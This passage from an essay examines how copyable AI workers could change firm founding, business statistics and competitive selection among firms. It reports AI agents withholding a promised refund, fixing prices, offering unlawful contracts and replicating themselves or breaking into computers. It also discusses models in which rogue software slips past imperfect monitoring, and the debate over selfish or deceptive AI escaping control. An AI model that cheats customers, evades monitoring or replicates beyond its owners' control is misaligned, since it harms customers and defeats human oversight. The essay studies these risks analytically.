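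Official statistics would also treat the three cases differently. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) distinguishes an establishment, usually a single place of business, from a firm, which may own many. Its figures by firm size group establishments with the same corporate parent, so the 1,000 subsidiaries would count as part of one firm. But the data leave out establishments with no employees, so if all the bookkeepers were software, none of the new offices would appear, whoever owned them. A boom in fully automated firms would show up in company registrations and sales, but barely in the data that economists usually trust most.

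### What copying leaves scarce

Copying removes the cost and delay of recruiting and training, but a new firm would still need money and hardware to run its workers. In the earlier example, 1,000 house-sale offices with five workers each, at $10,000 a year for each worker, would need $50 million for the first year's hardware and support. Enough hardware would also have to exist.

Copying workers does not get a firm founded faster if another step takes longer than hiring and training. Suppose hiring and training take four months and a licence takes nine. If the founder starts both at once, the firm opens after nine months whether its staff are human or copied.

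Customers may be the hardest thing to multiply. The best evidence comes from software, where AI has already made production much cheaper. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Using every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of batches of code changes developers saved by 180%, the number of projects by 50%, and the number of finished releases by 30%.

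Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the work that people still do after the code exists, such as reviewing it and preparing the launch. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between what AI supplies and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. To see how much this matters, take a stage of production in which the two start out equally important:

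Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

In this model, a stage's output depends on AI input and human effort, and all three start at 1. Doubling the AI input raises output by 21%, and making it infinite raises output by only 26% unless people also do more. If founding a firm has stages like this, copying workers without limit would increase foundings only modestly until AI could also take over the remaining human steps.

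Demirer and colleagues also tracked four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store from mid-2025, more mildly on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and a larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. Either the extra apps are poor or people are slow to discover new ones, and the data can't separate these explanations.

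A copied team that makes good apps would escape the first problem but not the second. The study leaves out software that companies buy or build for internal use, which could matter here. Eastwood also notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate the newest agents' effect on releases, because those agents could not release software themselves.

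### Who answers for the company?

A new company also needs a legally responsible person. Since May 2019, anyone applying for a US business tax number has had to give the personal tax number of a "responsible party", according to the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* (2026). An existing company can no longer use its own number to apply for another. The tax authority issues only one number per responsible party per day, so registering the 1,000 bookkeeping companies would take one person almost three years, or ten people 100 days.

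Company law often requires human directors as well. Every director of a Delaware corporation must be a natural person, and a British company needs at least one director who is. Limited liability companies have looser rules because their owners can largely write the terms that govern them. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a founder could use those terms to bind such a company to a program's decisions and then withdraw, leaving the program in effective control. Other lawyers dispute that courts would accept this.

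None of these rules stops AI from managing a firm. In *Looking back from 2041*, all but two small countries still require human boards, but board members increasingly let AI systems do much or all of the work. If the law developed that way, hiring a human director would be one more cost of starting a firm, like a registration fee. But the cost might be substantial, because a director who signs for 1,000 firms may be held responsible for what all of them do.

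Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to settle who is accountable. One is to register every agent that makes contracts to a person or company that is liable for everything the agent does. They doubt this would be simple, since few legal systems hold people responsible for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent. The other is to give agents legal personhood, as the law already does for corporations. An agent could then be sued in its own name, but it would need assets for a court to seize. Founders would then need capital again. If each of the 1,000 companies had to hold $100,000 against possible claims, founding them would tie up $100 million, regardless of what the workers cost.

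### Agents that ran a shop

Few people have let an AI agent run a real business. The best-known trial is Project Vend, in which Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the shelves. The shop started with $1,000 and ended with a little under $800. The agent ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks worth $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a while told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

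The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models with better tools and added a second agent as chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. The agents still made legal mistakes. They were ready to sign a contract for future delivery of onions that a 1958 US law forbids, and one offered a security job at less than California's minimum wage. Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* tested another version in their newsroom and persuaded it to give away nearly all its stock, including a games console, and it finished more than $1,000 in the red.

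Simulations allow longer trials. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine to run, with a $2 daily fee. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for a human who tried it once. But its worst run lost money, ending with $476. Agents lost track of orders or treated them as delivered before they had arrived, and one tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

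A harder version covers a full simulated year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished it with about $5,500 in November 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make around $63,000. Opus 4.6 earned some of its money by promising a customer a refund and not paying it. In a version with competitors, it also arranged to fix prices. A human owner might be held responsible for either act.

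The models in these trials are older than the best ones now on sale, so their losses are weak evidence about what an agent could do in late 2026. The improvement within a year is stronger evidence. But in every trial, people had already founded the business. They chose the trade, supplied the money and premises, and in the office shops provided curious customers. The trials tested whether an agent can keep a small firm going, which is only part of what Patel's 100 copied founders would have to do.

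### More applications, hardly more employers

Marginal Revolution's *New Business Formation is Surging–Again* (2026) cites a count of 2.9 million state filings to register new US businesses in the first five months of 2026, the strongest start to a year on record. Business creation has also reached record levels in France, largely because of one-person "micro-entrepreneurs".

Most applications to register a business never lead to a job. The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026) lists 534,947 applications for a business tax number in September 2026. The bureau expects 29,022 of those businesses, or about 5%, to start paying wages within a year. From February to September, monthly applications rose by 8%, from 496,443, while the number of expected employers rose by 0.1%, from 28,994.

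The Census Bureau uses a model to estimate the number of expected employers. In March 2026, it had payroll data only to the end of 2023, so it estimated the rest from the kinds of application that had led to payrolls in the past. If AI now lets founders put off hiring, the estimate is probably too high. The Bureau estimated that February's applications would produce 39,399 employers within two years. A full year of applications at that pace would produce about 473,000, almost the same as the number of firms that started in 2021.

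O'Trakoun (2026), in *Application Accepted*, was more hopeful. An economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, he noted that weekly applications had climbed from about 80,000 in early 2025 to nearly 130,000 that December, before easing to about 110,000 by the end of February. New workplaces have usually followed applications, so he expected more of them. His data on workplaces ended in June 2025, and the later figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics give his forecast little support so far:

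| Twelve months | New establishments with employees | Jobs per new establishment |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,038,000 | 3.3 |
| 2022 | 1,407,000 | 2.9 |
| 2024 | 1,291,000 | 3.0 |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,299,000 | 3.0 |

The large increase came between 2019 and 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. Since 2024 the total has risen by less than 1%. New establishments have not become smaller since 2022, which is some evidence that AI is not shrinking the typical new employer. Applicants from late 2025 may still hire, so O'Trakoun could yet be right.

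These figures include new branches of existing firms, so they don't measure how fast new firms are founded. Their level is also uncertain. *New U.S. Business Establishments* (2026) reports that by 2023 the bureau counted about 1.6 million more establishments than the Census Bureau did, partly because its count includes many employers who care for elderly and disabled people. This difference affects comparisons over many years more than it affects the flat trend since 2024.

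### The solo founder

Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026) reports a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of the Census data. Applications from one-person firms, which don't plan to employ anyone, rose by more than 20% from early 2025, while those from likely employers stayed roughly flat. Nearly half the growth in solo applications came from industries that use a lot of AI, such as technology, finance and professional services.

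Startups that hope to grow show a similar change. Carta, which keeps ownership records for startups, found in its *Solo Founders Report 2025* (2025) that the share with a single founder rose from 23.7% in 2019 to 36.3% in the first half of 2025. The rise began well before AI agents were useful. According to Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026), the share has doubled in ten years, but it jumped from 31% to 36% between 2024 and 2025. Among startups that raised venture capital, teams of two were still the most common.

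AI seems to reduce the number of staff that startups need, though a firm with one founder may still employ people. Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, found that startups whose work was more exposed to AI cut employment within two quarters of ChatGPT's release, mainly in junior roles. These startups also became more productive and moved through funding rounds faster. Investors switched to smaller, more frequent investments, which helped more firms to start. Patel's $100 million per founder may therefore be far more than most copied founders would need.

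Marginal Revolution also cites data from Stripe, a payments company. Businesses that joined Stripe in 2025 were about 30% more likely to reach $1 million in revenue within a year than those that joined in 2023, and about three times as likely as those that joined in 2019. These figures suggest that the boom is more than paperwork, though Stripe's customers are not typical of all new businesses.

### How much of this is AI?

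Two studies compare industries to separate the effect of AI from other changes since 2022. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) found 20% more startup formation in industries more exposed to generative AI than in less exposed ones. The startups were smaller, but there were enough of them to raise total employment in those industries.

Gallacher (2026), in *Firm Entry and AI Exposure*, compared business applications in October 2022 and March 2026 across 19 sectors. They grew by 46% in professional services, which is highly exposed to AI, and by 7% in construction, which is less exposed. The link between exposure and growth appeared briefly in early 2023, faded, and then strengthened steadily from spring 2024. This timing fits the arrival of better models. But applications in finance, the most exposed sector, also grew by only 7%, and when Gallacher divided the economy into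 83 industries, the link was clear only if larger industries were given more weight. He also warns that the exposed industries are mostly office work, which also gained from the move to remote work.

Gallacher found that total applications had fallen since 2022 both from businesses planning to pay wages and from corporations. So the overall boom in applications isn't evidence of a boom in ordinary firms.

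Other causes have nothing to do with AI. Axios mentions tax changes that pushed people who sell on Etsy and eBay to register as businesses. Williams (2026), of the US Small Business Administration, attributes a disproportionate share of the 2025 increase to retail. Retail applications are also very erratic. They fell by about 32,000 between January and February 2026, slightly more than total applications did. In Marketplace's *New retail business applications are up, according to Census data* (2025), the investor Sarah Kunst suggests that layoffs, tariffs and stagnant wages are driving people to start side businesses, and that registering online has become very easy. She also cites the fear that AI will take people's jobs. If this is a cause, AI would be increasing the number of founders without helping them run their firms.

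Some registrations don't represent a separate business. Wyoming's filings rose by 21% in a year, and Entrepreneur's *Business Formation Is Booming. What's Driving the Surge?* points to the state's low costs and simple rules, which attract holding companies and online owners from elsewhere. Like the bookkeeping firm with its subsidiaries, a person with four Wyoming companies adds four registrations but at most one firm.

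AI has probably added to the number of one-person businesses since 2024, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many. Nearly all of these businesses start from scratch, whereas the new firms in Patel's essay would begin as copies of a team that had already succeeded.

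## Would competition select among firms more strongly?

Competition may affect firms differently if new ones start as copies of a successful team. Today, weak firms close and strong ones grow, but a new restaurant doesn't inherit whatever made the best restaurant in town so good. Patel thinks automated firms would inherit those qualities, and he calls this evolvability the most profound difference between them and human firms. Automated firms might then improve over generations as plants and animals do under natural selection, but much faster.

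### Why human firms evolve so little

The population geneticist George Price found an equation that splits the change in any population into two parts. For firms, it is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is a trait of a firm, such as how long its customers wait, and Δz̄ is the change in its average over one round of competition. A firm's w is the number of firms it leaves in the next round, counting itself if it survives, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term is the effect of selection, because the covariance, Cov(w, z), measures how far w and z rise and fall together. The second term is the effect of transmission, where Δz is the difference in z between a firm and the average of the firms it leaves in the next round, and E is the average over all firms.

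In the earlier example, five coffee shops have waits of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 minutes. The slowest closes, and the owner of the fastest opens another. The fastest shop has a w of 2, the slowest has 0 and the rest have 1, so the selection term is −0.8 minutes. If the new shop is as quick as the original, the transmission term is zero and the average wait falls from 4 minutes to 3.2. But if the new shop has new staff and takes 4 minutes, the owner's two shops average 3 minutes instead of 2. The transmission term is then +0.4, and the average wait across all five shops falls only to 3.6.

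Without inheritance, the improvement also stops early. Each new shop's time is drawn from the old range, so few will beat 2 minutes. If new shops inherit the 2-minute routine and vary around it, one of them may take 1.5 minutes, and the shops that inherit its routine will start from that time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky applies Price's equation to companies in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (Read the Sequences). Much of a company's character comes from its leaders, and a spin-off cannot copy its parent's chief executive. A spin-off may resemble its parent a little, but if companies don't resemble their ancestors four generations back, the effects of any earlier selection are lost. DNA copying makes only about one error per 100 million bases in each generation, so a gene with a 3% advantage can spread through a population over 768 generations and still be intact when another gene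 that depends on it appears.

The effect of inheritance compounds over generations. If each generation of firms keeps a tenth of its parent's difference from the average, the grandchildren keep 1% of the original difference and the great-grandchildren 0.1%. If each generation keeps nine-tenths, more than a third is left after ten generations.

Yudkowsky accepts that incompetent companies go bust, which makes competent ones more common. Similarly, he says, stars that explode soon after forming are rarer in the night sky than stars that last. A long-lived star doesn't pass on its longevity, so nobody expects stars to develop complex machinery for burning longer. He thinks nearly all the complex features of a company come from human intelligence rather than from bankruptcy.

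Branwen reaches a similar conclusion in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. Evolution requires things that vary, face selection and replicate, and he thinks companies don't replicate. A division that a great company spins off may have none of its parent's strengths, and great companies struggle to preserve their culture. If companies did replicate, the descendants of one very efficient company would have taken over industry after industry, until even more efficient mutants replaced them. Branwen thinks the average corporation is instead little more efficient than it was 50 years ago, apart from new technology.

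The productivity gaps between firms are consistent with this. The economist Chad Syverson found that in a typical US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found gaps of about five to one in China and India. If the best firms could copy themselves, these gaps should close quickly.

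Roughly 8% of US firms with employees close in a typical year. Suppose these were always the least productive 8%, and that productivity follows a bell curve with the spread Syverson found. Their closure would raise the average productivity of the remaining firms by about 0.16 standard deviations, or 4%. If new firms matched the survivors, closures alone would raise productivity by 4% a year, about twice the long-run growth of US output per hour from all causes. So either many of the firms that close are not the least productive, or new firms are much less productive than the survivors.

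### What copying changes

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel quotes Branwen's puzzle about why companies don't clone themselves and answers that AI firms could, because they are made of code instead of people. He compares this change to the step from bacteria, which have stayed simple for three billion years, to the complex cells that gave rise to plants and animals. The comparison is only an analogy, and he notes that a biologist has corrected some of it. His argument about replication is stronger because it supplies the condition Branwen says is missing.

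Suppose that in each round the firms that survive and multiply are, on average, half a standard deviation more productive than the whole group. The next generation keeps a share of that advantage equal to the heritability, so average productivity rises by 0.05 standard deviations if heritability is 0.1 and by 0.45 if it is 0.9. Given the spread of productivity in US manufacturing, those are gains of about 1% and 12% a round.

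Even with perfect inheritance, a better type of firm can take a long time to spread. Imagine a type that makes up 1% of firms and grows 10% faster than the others in each round. There is one such firm for every 99 others at the start, and the type reaches 99% when there are 99 for every other firm. The ratio has to grow 9,801-fold, which takes about 96 rounds at 10% a round. Larger advantages shorten the process a great deal:

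| Growth advantage per round | Rounds to go from 1% to 99% | With yearly rounds | With monthly rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96 | 96 years | 8 years |
| 50% | 23 | 23 years | 23 months |
| 100% | 13 | 13 years | 13 months |

Patel's claim that competition would select AI firms "at unprecedented speed" therefore combines several changes. The amount a trait shifts in a year is roughly heritability times selection intensity times the number of rounds. Copying raises heritability, but it doesn't by itself make customers quicker to leave a bad firm, or bring forward the day on which a firm runs out of money. With invented figures, the yearly shift in standard deviations might look like this:

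| | Heritability | Intensity per round | Rounds a year | Shift in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human firms | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Faithful copies | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Faithful copies, monthly rounds | 0.9 | 0.2 | 12 | 2.16 |
| Faithful copies, monthly rounds, weaker selection in each | 0.9 | 0.02 | 12 | 0.22 |

If monthly rounds separate good firms from bad ones only a tenth as well as yearly rounds do, the extra rounds add hardly anything.

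A heritability of 0.9 is also optimistic for profits, even if the workers are exact copies. An automated firm could pass on more than its model. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list prompts, memories, tools, code, policies and adapters (small files that adjust how a model behaves) as things AI systems could inherit. But a bookkeeping team that succeeds with dentists in one city may owe half its success to weak local competitors. If half the variation in profits comes from the team and half from the city, a perfect copy sent to a random city keeps, on average, half of the original's advantage. Heritability is then 0.5, and better copying can't raise it.

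### Perfect copies leave nothing to choose between

Competition can select only among firms that differ, and exact copying removes the differences. Suppose investors replaced every firm in an industry with a copy of the best of 1,000. The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, so if teams accounted for all the variation in Syverson's data, the typical firm would become more than twice as productive. This gain would happen only once, because every firm would then have an equally good team and which ones failed would not affect the average.

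Yudkowsky makes this point with nanodevices, hypothetical microscopic machines that build copies of themselves. Engineers could encrypt the building instructions so that a single wrong digit would scramble them. A device might still pass on a helpful assembly error, but in his example the error shortens the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999, far too little for selection to act on. The devices would also run out of raw material after a few generations, and they could evolve further only if many of them kept dying and freeing up resources for new ones.

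Automated firms would probably vary more than that, because their owners would keep changing them. A firm might try a new way of chasing unpaid bills in one office, compare the results with those of its other offices, and copy the method if it works. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* points out that AI systems, unlike organisms, can inherit what their predecessors learned and can improve by design rather than through random mutation. In Price's equation, these improvements belong to the transmission term, since offspring turn out better than their parents. Firms could therefore improve very quickly with little selection. If every firm soon adopted the new way of chasing bills, average performance would rise, but the method wouldn't affect which firms survived.

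If every bookkeeping firm rents the same model, the model's quality cannot explain which firm wins. Competition would then select among the things that still differ, such as prompts, private data and customers. Competition between developers could be quick, because a bookkeeping firm can change its model without going bankrupt, but switching changes little if the rival models are nearly equal.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how much selection can do with prompts alone. Each market had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 per answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the program picked one of the five most profitable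 survivors, had the model rewrite its prompt with some variation, and gave the new version to a replacement.

In one kind of market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. At the initial accuracy of 37%, an agent lost an average of 215 units a round, enough to bankrupt it in about five rounds. Accuracy reached 94% by the last round. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. Their average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and their accuracy fell to 10%, because agents that wrote less also did less of the reasoning that leads to a correct answer. No agent knew the rules or received any feedback, so none could have been trying to game the market.

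Pilgrim and colleagues also ran the experiment with no market, removing two agents at random in each round. Accuracy still rose, from 38% to 67%, although with only ten runs this could have been chance. The model's rewriting may therefore have improved the prompts without selection, and selection may explain only about half of the rise to 94%. The fall to 10% is better evidence of selection, because accuracy rose when agents were removed at random.

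The runs also show that variation can disappear quickly. Without a market, an average of 6.7 of the 20 original agents' prompts still had descendants at the end. In the market that charged for tokens, the average was 1.3, and in eight of the ten runs every surviving agent descended from one original agent. Rewriting the prompts kept adding some variation, but a firm that copied its prompts exactly would not have that source of variation.

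### How long does it take to find the better firm?

The arithmetic market scored each answer immediately, but real profits are much noisier. Suppose one firm earns an average of $10,000 a month more than its rival, but luck gives each firm's monthly profit a standard deviation of about $50,000. The better firm earns more in 56% of months. Its total profit is higher 69% of the time over one year and 86% of the time over five years. It would take more than 11 years for that figure to reach 95%.

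An investor who copied the more profitable firm every month would therefore copy the worse firm, because it had been lucky, almost as often as the better one. This is the main reason to doubt that faster copying would bring equally fast selection. A larger difference between the firms would make the better one much easier to identify. If it earned $50,000 a month more than the other, six months of profits would be enough to reach the same 95%.

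Copying can also speed up the test. If each firm ran 135 copies in similar cities, one month of profits would be as informative as those 11 years, as long as luck in one city was unrelated to luck in another. A recession or a change in tax law would affect all the copies of both firms at once, so extra copies would not reveal which firm copes better with recessions. The investor would also have to pay for 270 offices to compare two teams.

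Managers could look at error rates and complaints instead of waiting for profits, though Branwen's warning about planning for the wrong goal applies to these measures. Such measures are most useful for standard work like bookkeeping, where it is fairly clear what counts as a mistake. For a new kind of product, nobody may know for years which firm had the right idea.

### Selection among values

In his 1994 essay, Hanson applied Darwinian reasoning to people's values rather than firms. If children inherit values from their parents, then after enough generations the most common values should be those that lead to the most descendants. He mentioned the Hutterites, an American religious group that had averaged nine children per family for a century. But human generations are long, and he thought the world was changing too fast for this process to keep up.

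Hanson expected copying to speed up Darwinian selection of values. An upload could have many descendants as soon as somebody paid for the hardware, and they would start with exactly the same values. Children pick up many values from people other than their parents, but Hanson thought copies would be much less open to such influences. As wages fell, the uploads willing to work for the least would take over, and their values, including a love of life even when it was hard, would become dominant.

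Hanson expected that, over many generations of copying, selection would favour whatever gave a lineage the highest long-term return on its investments. Uploads who were reluctant to copy themselves would lose ground. Those who made copies only because they enjoyed having them around would multiply for a while but then lose out too, because the copies would not pay for themselves. Uploads would give up luxuries that didn't make them more productive but keep leisure that paid for itself.

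Attitudes to death would also change. Suppose a copy costs $10,000 and has a 30% chance of earning $50,000, but otherwise earns nothing and has to end. Many people would refuse to make a copy that would probably die. A lineage that made 1,000 such copies would spend $10 million and get back about $15 million, as long as the copies succeeded or failed independently. It could then afford more copies than a cautious lineage. Hanson thought selection would favour people who saw the end of a copy as something like forgetting a drunken party.

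Selection could be very fast at first because it only requires choosing among people who already exist. After that, as Hanson recognised, values could evolve only as fast as they drifted with age or adapted to extreme circumstances. Copies of the same few people would differ too little for selection to have much more effect. He suggested that someone might speed up these changes with drugs or even torture, repeating each experiment from the same saved mind, though he didn't advocate this and doubted it would be necessary.

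Developers can retrain AI agents, so the agents' values could shift more in one new version than in many rounds of copying. Selection would still matter if customers or investors kept rewarding a trait that developers hadn't intended.

### Machines that favour more machines

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, show how this could go wrong even in a perfectly competitive market. They imagine an economy that uses machines and electricity to produce consumer goods and more machines. The supply of electricity is fixed. Each machine lasts one round, and its software decides how to divide its output between the two and copies itself into every machine it makes.

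Suppose a machine produces three units in a round. With efficient software, it makes one replacement machine and two units of consumer goods. A copying error then creates a variant that makes 1.1 machines and 1.9 units of goods. If nobody can tell the machines apart, both kinds sell for the same price and get the same electricity. After 50 rounds at that rate, each variant machine has 117 descendants, while each efficient machine has one.

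As machines multiply, each gets less electricity and produces less. The process ends when each machine produces just enough to replace itself and nothing is left for people to consume. This can happen even if no software pursues goals of its own. Ely and Szentes prove that it is the only stable outcome if machines are indistinguishable.

If buyers can see exactly what software a machine contains, the efficient economy can survive. Buyers then pay nothing for rogue machines, so a firm that owns one loses money by making more of them. The firm gives the machine less electricity, and the rogue software dies out.

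The most surprising result is for the case in between. Buyers see how many machines a given machine made, but with a random error of up to some size a. In the efficient economy, a machine makes one copy, so a reading above 1 + a proves that something is wrong. If the market destroys every copy that comes with such a reading, rogue software that makes h copies still multiplies in each round by

h × G(1 + a − h)

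where G is the probability that the error is small enough to hide the extra copies. Suppose errors go up to 0.1 in either direction and get steadily rarer towards the extremes. A machine that makes 1.01 copies gives itself away only 0.5% of the time, so its numbers grow by about 0.5% a round. Ely and Szentes prove that some small deviation always gets through, however precise the readings are. As long as monitoring is imperfect, the only stable outcome is again one in which people consume nothing.

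The proof assumes that the probability of an error falls smoothly to zero as its size approaches the maximum. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, monitoring would detect the same machine 5% of the time and its numbers would shrink by about 4% a round. The theorem also doesn't establish how quickly rogue software would take over. In the smooth example, the most successful rogue software grows by about 0.5% a round, so it would take about 1,900 rounds to go from 1% to 99% of machines. With errors a tenth as large, it would take more than 180,000 rounds. Good monitoring could therefore make the problem negligible in practice, even though the efficient economy is technically unstable.

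The economist Tyler Cowen welcomed the model in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* but suggested several changes. He thought rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. The model already partly accounts for this, because extra machines share a fixed supply of electricity. That limits the number of machines but leaves nothing for people. The result could change if costs rose fast enough to stop the growth in machines earlier.

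Cowen also pointed out that in the draft he read, people's only defence was to destroy any mutant machine they detected. He suggested that a richer set of contracts between people and machines might give the machines better incentives, and that mutants might multiply at the expense of other machines instead of people. I think the most important restriction is that people in the model can't change the software. A real developer who noticed that consumption was falling could retrain it.

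An automated firm could still have a mild version of this problem. Its AI manager might spend slightly too much of the firm's revenue on more copies of its own model. Shareholders would see growth and somewhat disappointing profits, as they would at a firm that was investing sensibly for the future. If other firms copied the managers whose firms grew fastest, the habit would spread.

### Natural selection or domestication?

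Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued more broadly in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between companies and between armies would lead them to hand over more and more work to AI agents. The agents that spread furthest, he thought, would tend to be those that deceive others and gain power. On this view, selfish AIs could arise without anyone intending to build them, because developers who insist on unselfish ones may lose customers to those who don't.

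The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that AI development resembles dog breeding more than evolution in the wild. Companies, customers and regulators decide which models continue, and they prefer obedient and helpful ones. The more foresight goes into these choices, the less the process resembles blind natural selection. Boudry still considers evolution a danger. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he calls Darwinian selection a proven way to produce selfish creatures that works as well in software as in living things. He and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be gravely dangerous.

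In *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026, the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. They review decades of experiments with evolving software and conclude that, in ecosystems, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. One such system is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

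Müller and colleagues think current methods are moving from breeding towards an ecosystem. Developers already use evolutionary searches to find better prompts and models, and some agents rewrite their own code. They also doubt that breeding is safe. Farmers bred animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of their milk, which don't affect how easily people can control them. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people can control animals because people have superior cognitive ability.

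In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry objects that greater ability doesn't bring a desire to escape. Chess programs have been far better than any human for years and are no harder to control. He considers the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of self-improving coding agents, a breeding programme because its agents reproduce only if they do well on coding tests that people chose. Müller and colleagues present the system as a step towards open-ended evolution.

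Müller and colleagues argue that no single breeder is in charge once anyone can download and modify a model. A developer may select for docility, but a social network may then select for engagement and a criminal for the ability to attack. Boudry answers that dogs also had thousands of breeders with different aims, which produced many kinds of dog instead of one dangerous kind. An AI that a criminal breeds for attacks may do great harm, but it serves the criminal's purposes and not its own.

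*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that people who breed complex AI systems can judge them only by their behaviour, so they may miss a failure that is rare but catastrophic. It also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other computers to make copies. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders selected dogs by their appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics, but he still supports a ban on releasing agents that replicate themselves.

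Of Boudry's arguments, the one about deception matters most for firms. A moth's false eyespots count as deception because they help the moth's genes to spread. He writes that the same does not apply to a deployed language model, because "nothing about its future propagation depends on how successfully it 'deceives' anyone." This is broadly true of a chatbot whose developer retrains it after every scandal, but it would not be true of Patel's firms, because the most profitable team would get the most copies, however it made its profits.

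For example, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund in the simulated vending business but never paid it. An investor who ran 100 such businesses and copied the ten most profitable would favour agents that withheld refunds, even if the investor had never heard of the trick and would have disapproved of it. Similarly, Pilgrim and colleagues charged for tokens in a market and ended up with wrong answers. In the vending case, people would still control reproduction, so it would be a breeder scenario as Müller and colleagues define it, even though no breeder had chosen the trait that spread.

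Domestication therefore seems a good description of how developers select models, which they test in detail before release. It describes less well the selection of prompts, notes and business habits that firms build up around a model, if owners copy them because they are profitable, without reading them. There is little research on this second kind of selection. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a mathematical model of how the two populations affect each other's growth, leaves out selection through the organisations that develop and use AI.

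Rana and Singh propose that regulators check whether an AI system has everything it needs to evolve, including a way to make new instances, traits that persist in them, a source of variation and a selection pressure such as market performance. A chain of automated firms founded by copying the most profitable team would meet all these conditions, though an investor might still have to approve each copy. They also want developers of high-impact systems to record the descent of prompts, memories, tools and modified models. An investor who discovered that one firm was cheating its customers could then find out which other firms had inherited the practice.

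## How alike would the workers be, and what would sameness cost?

If firms employ copies of the same few workers, competition has less to select among. One way to measure how varied the workers are is the effective number of distinct workers, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares of work:

D = 1/(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Here s₁ is the share of the work that the first mind or model does, s₂ is the second's share, and so on. The sum of the squares is the chance that two randomly chosen pieces of work come from the same mind or model. If 1,000 clans each do an equal share of the work, this chance is one in 1,000, so D is 1,000. If four models do 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the work, the squares add up to 0.3 and D is about 3.3. In the translation agency described earlier, where one of ten translators handles 90% of the documents, D is only 1.2.

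The number of clans alone can therefore be misleading. The earlier power law that fitted Hanson's expectations gave the largest clan 22% of the work, and D would then be about 16. By this measure, an economy with hundreds of famous clans would be about as varied as one with 16 equal clans.

### How is AI work divided today?

Some of the most detailed public data come from OpenRouter, a platform that passes customers' requests to hundreds of AI models. It handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026. The shares below come from figures in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and *Los LLM chinos extienden su ventaja en el uso de API* (2026):

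| Model | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 7.3% |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3-Flash | 5.8% |
| Tencent Hy4 Flash | 4.9% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 2.0% |
| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1.9% |
| Three US models together | 9.1% |
| All other models | 37.9% |

D is between 8.4 and 9, depending on how the last two rows divide among individual models. If DeepSeek's two versions count as one worker, D is a little over six. Yicai Global points out that the table's figures leave out consumer apps and everything customers buy directly from developers or through cloud platforms, so they are not market shares.

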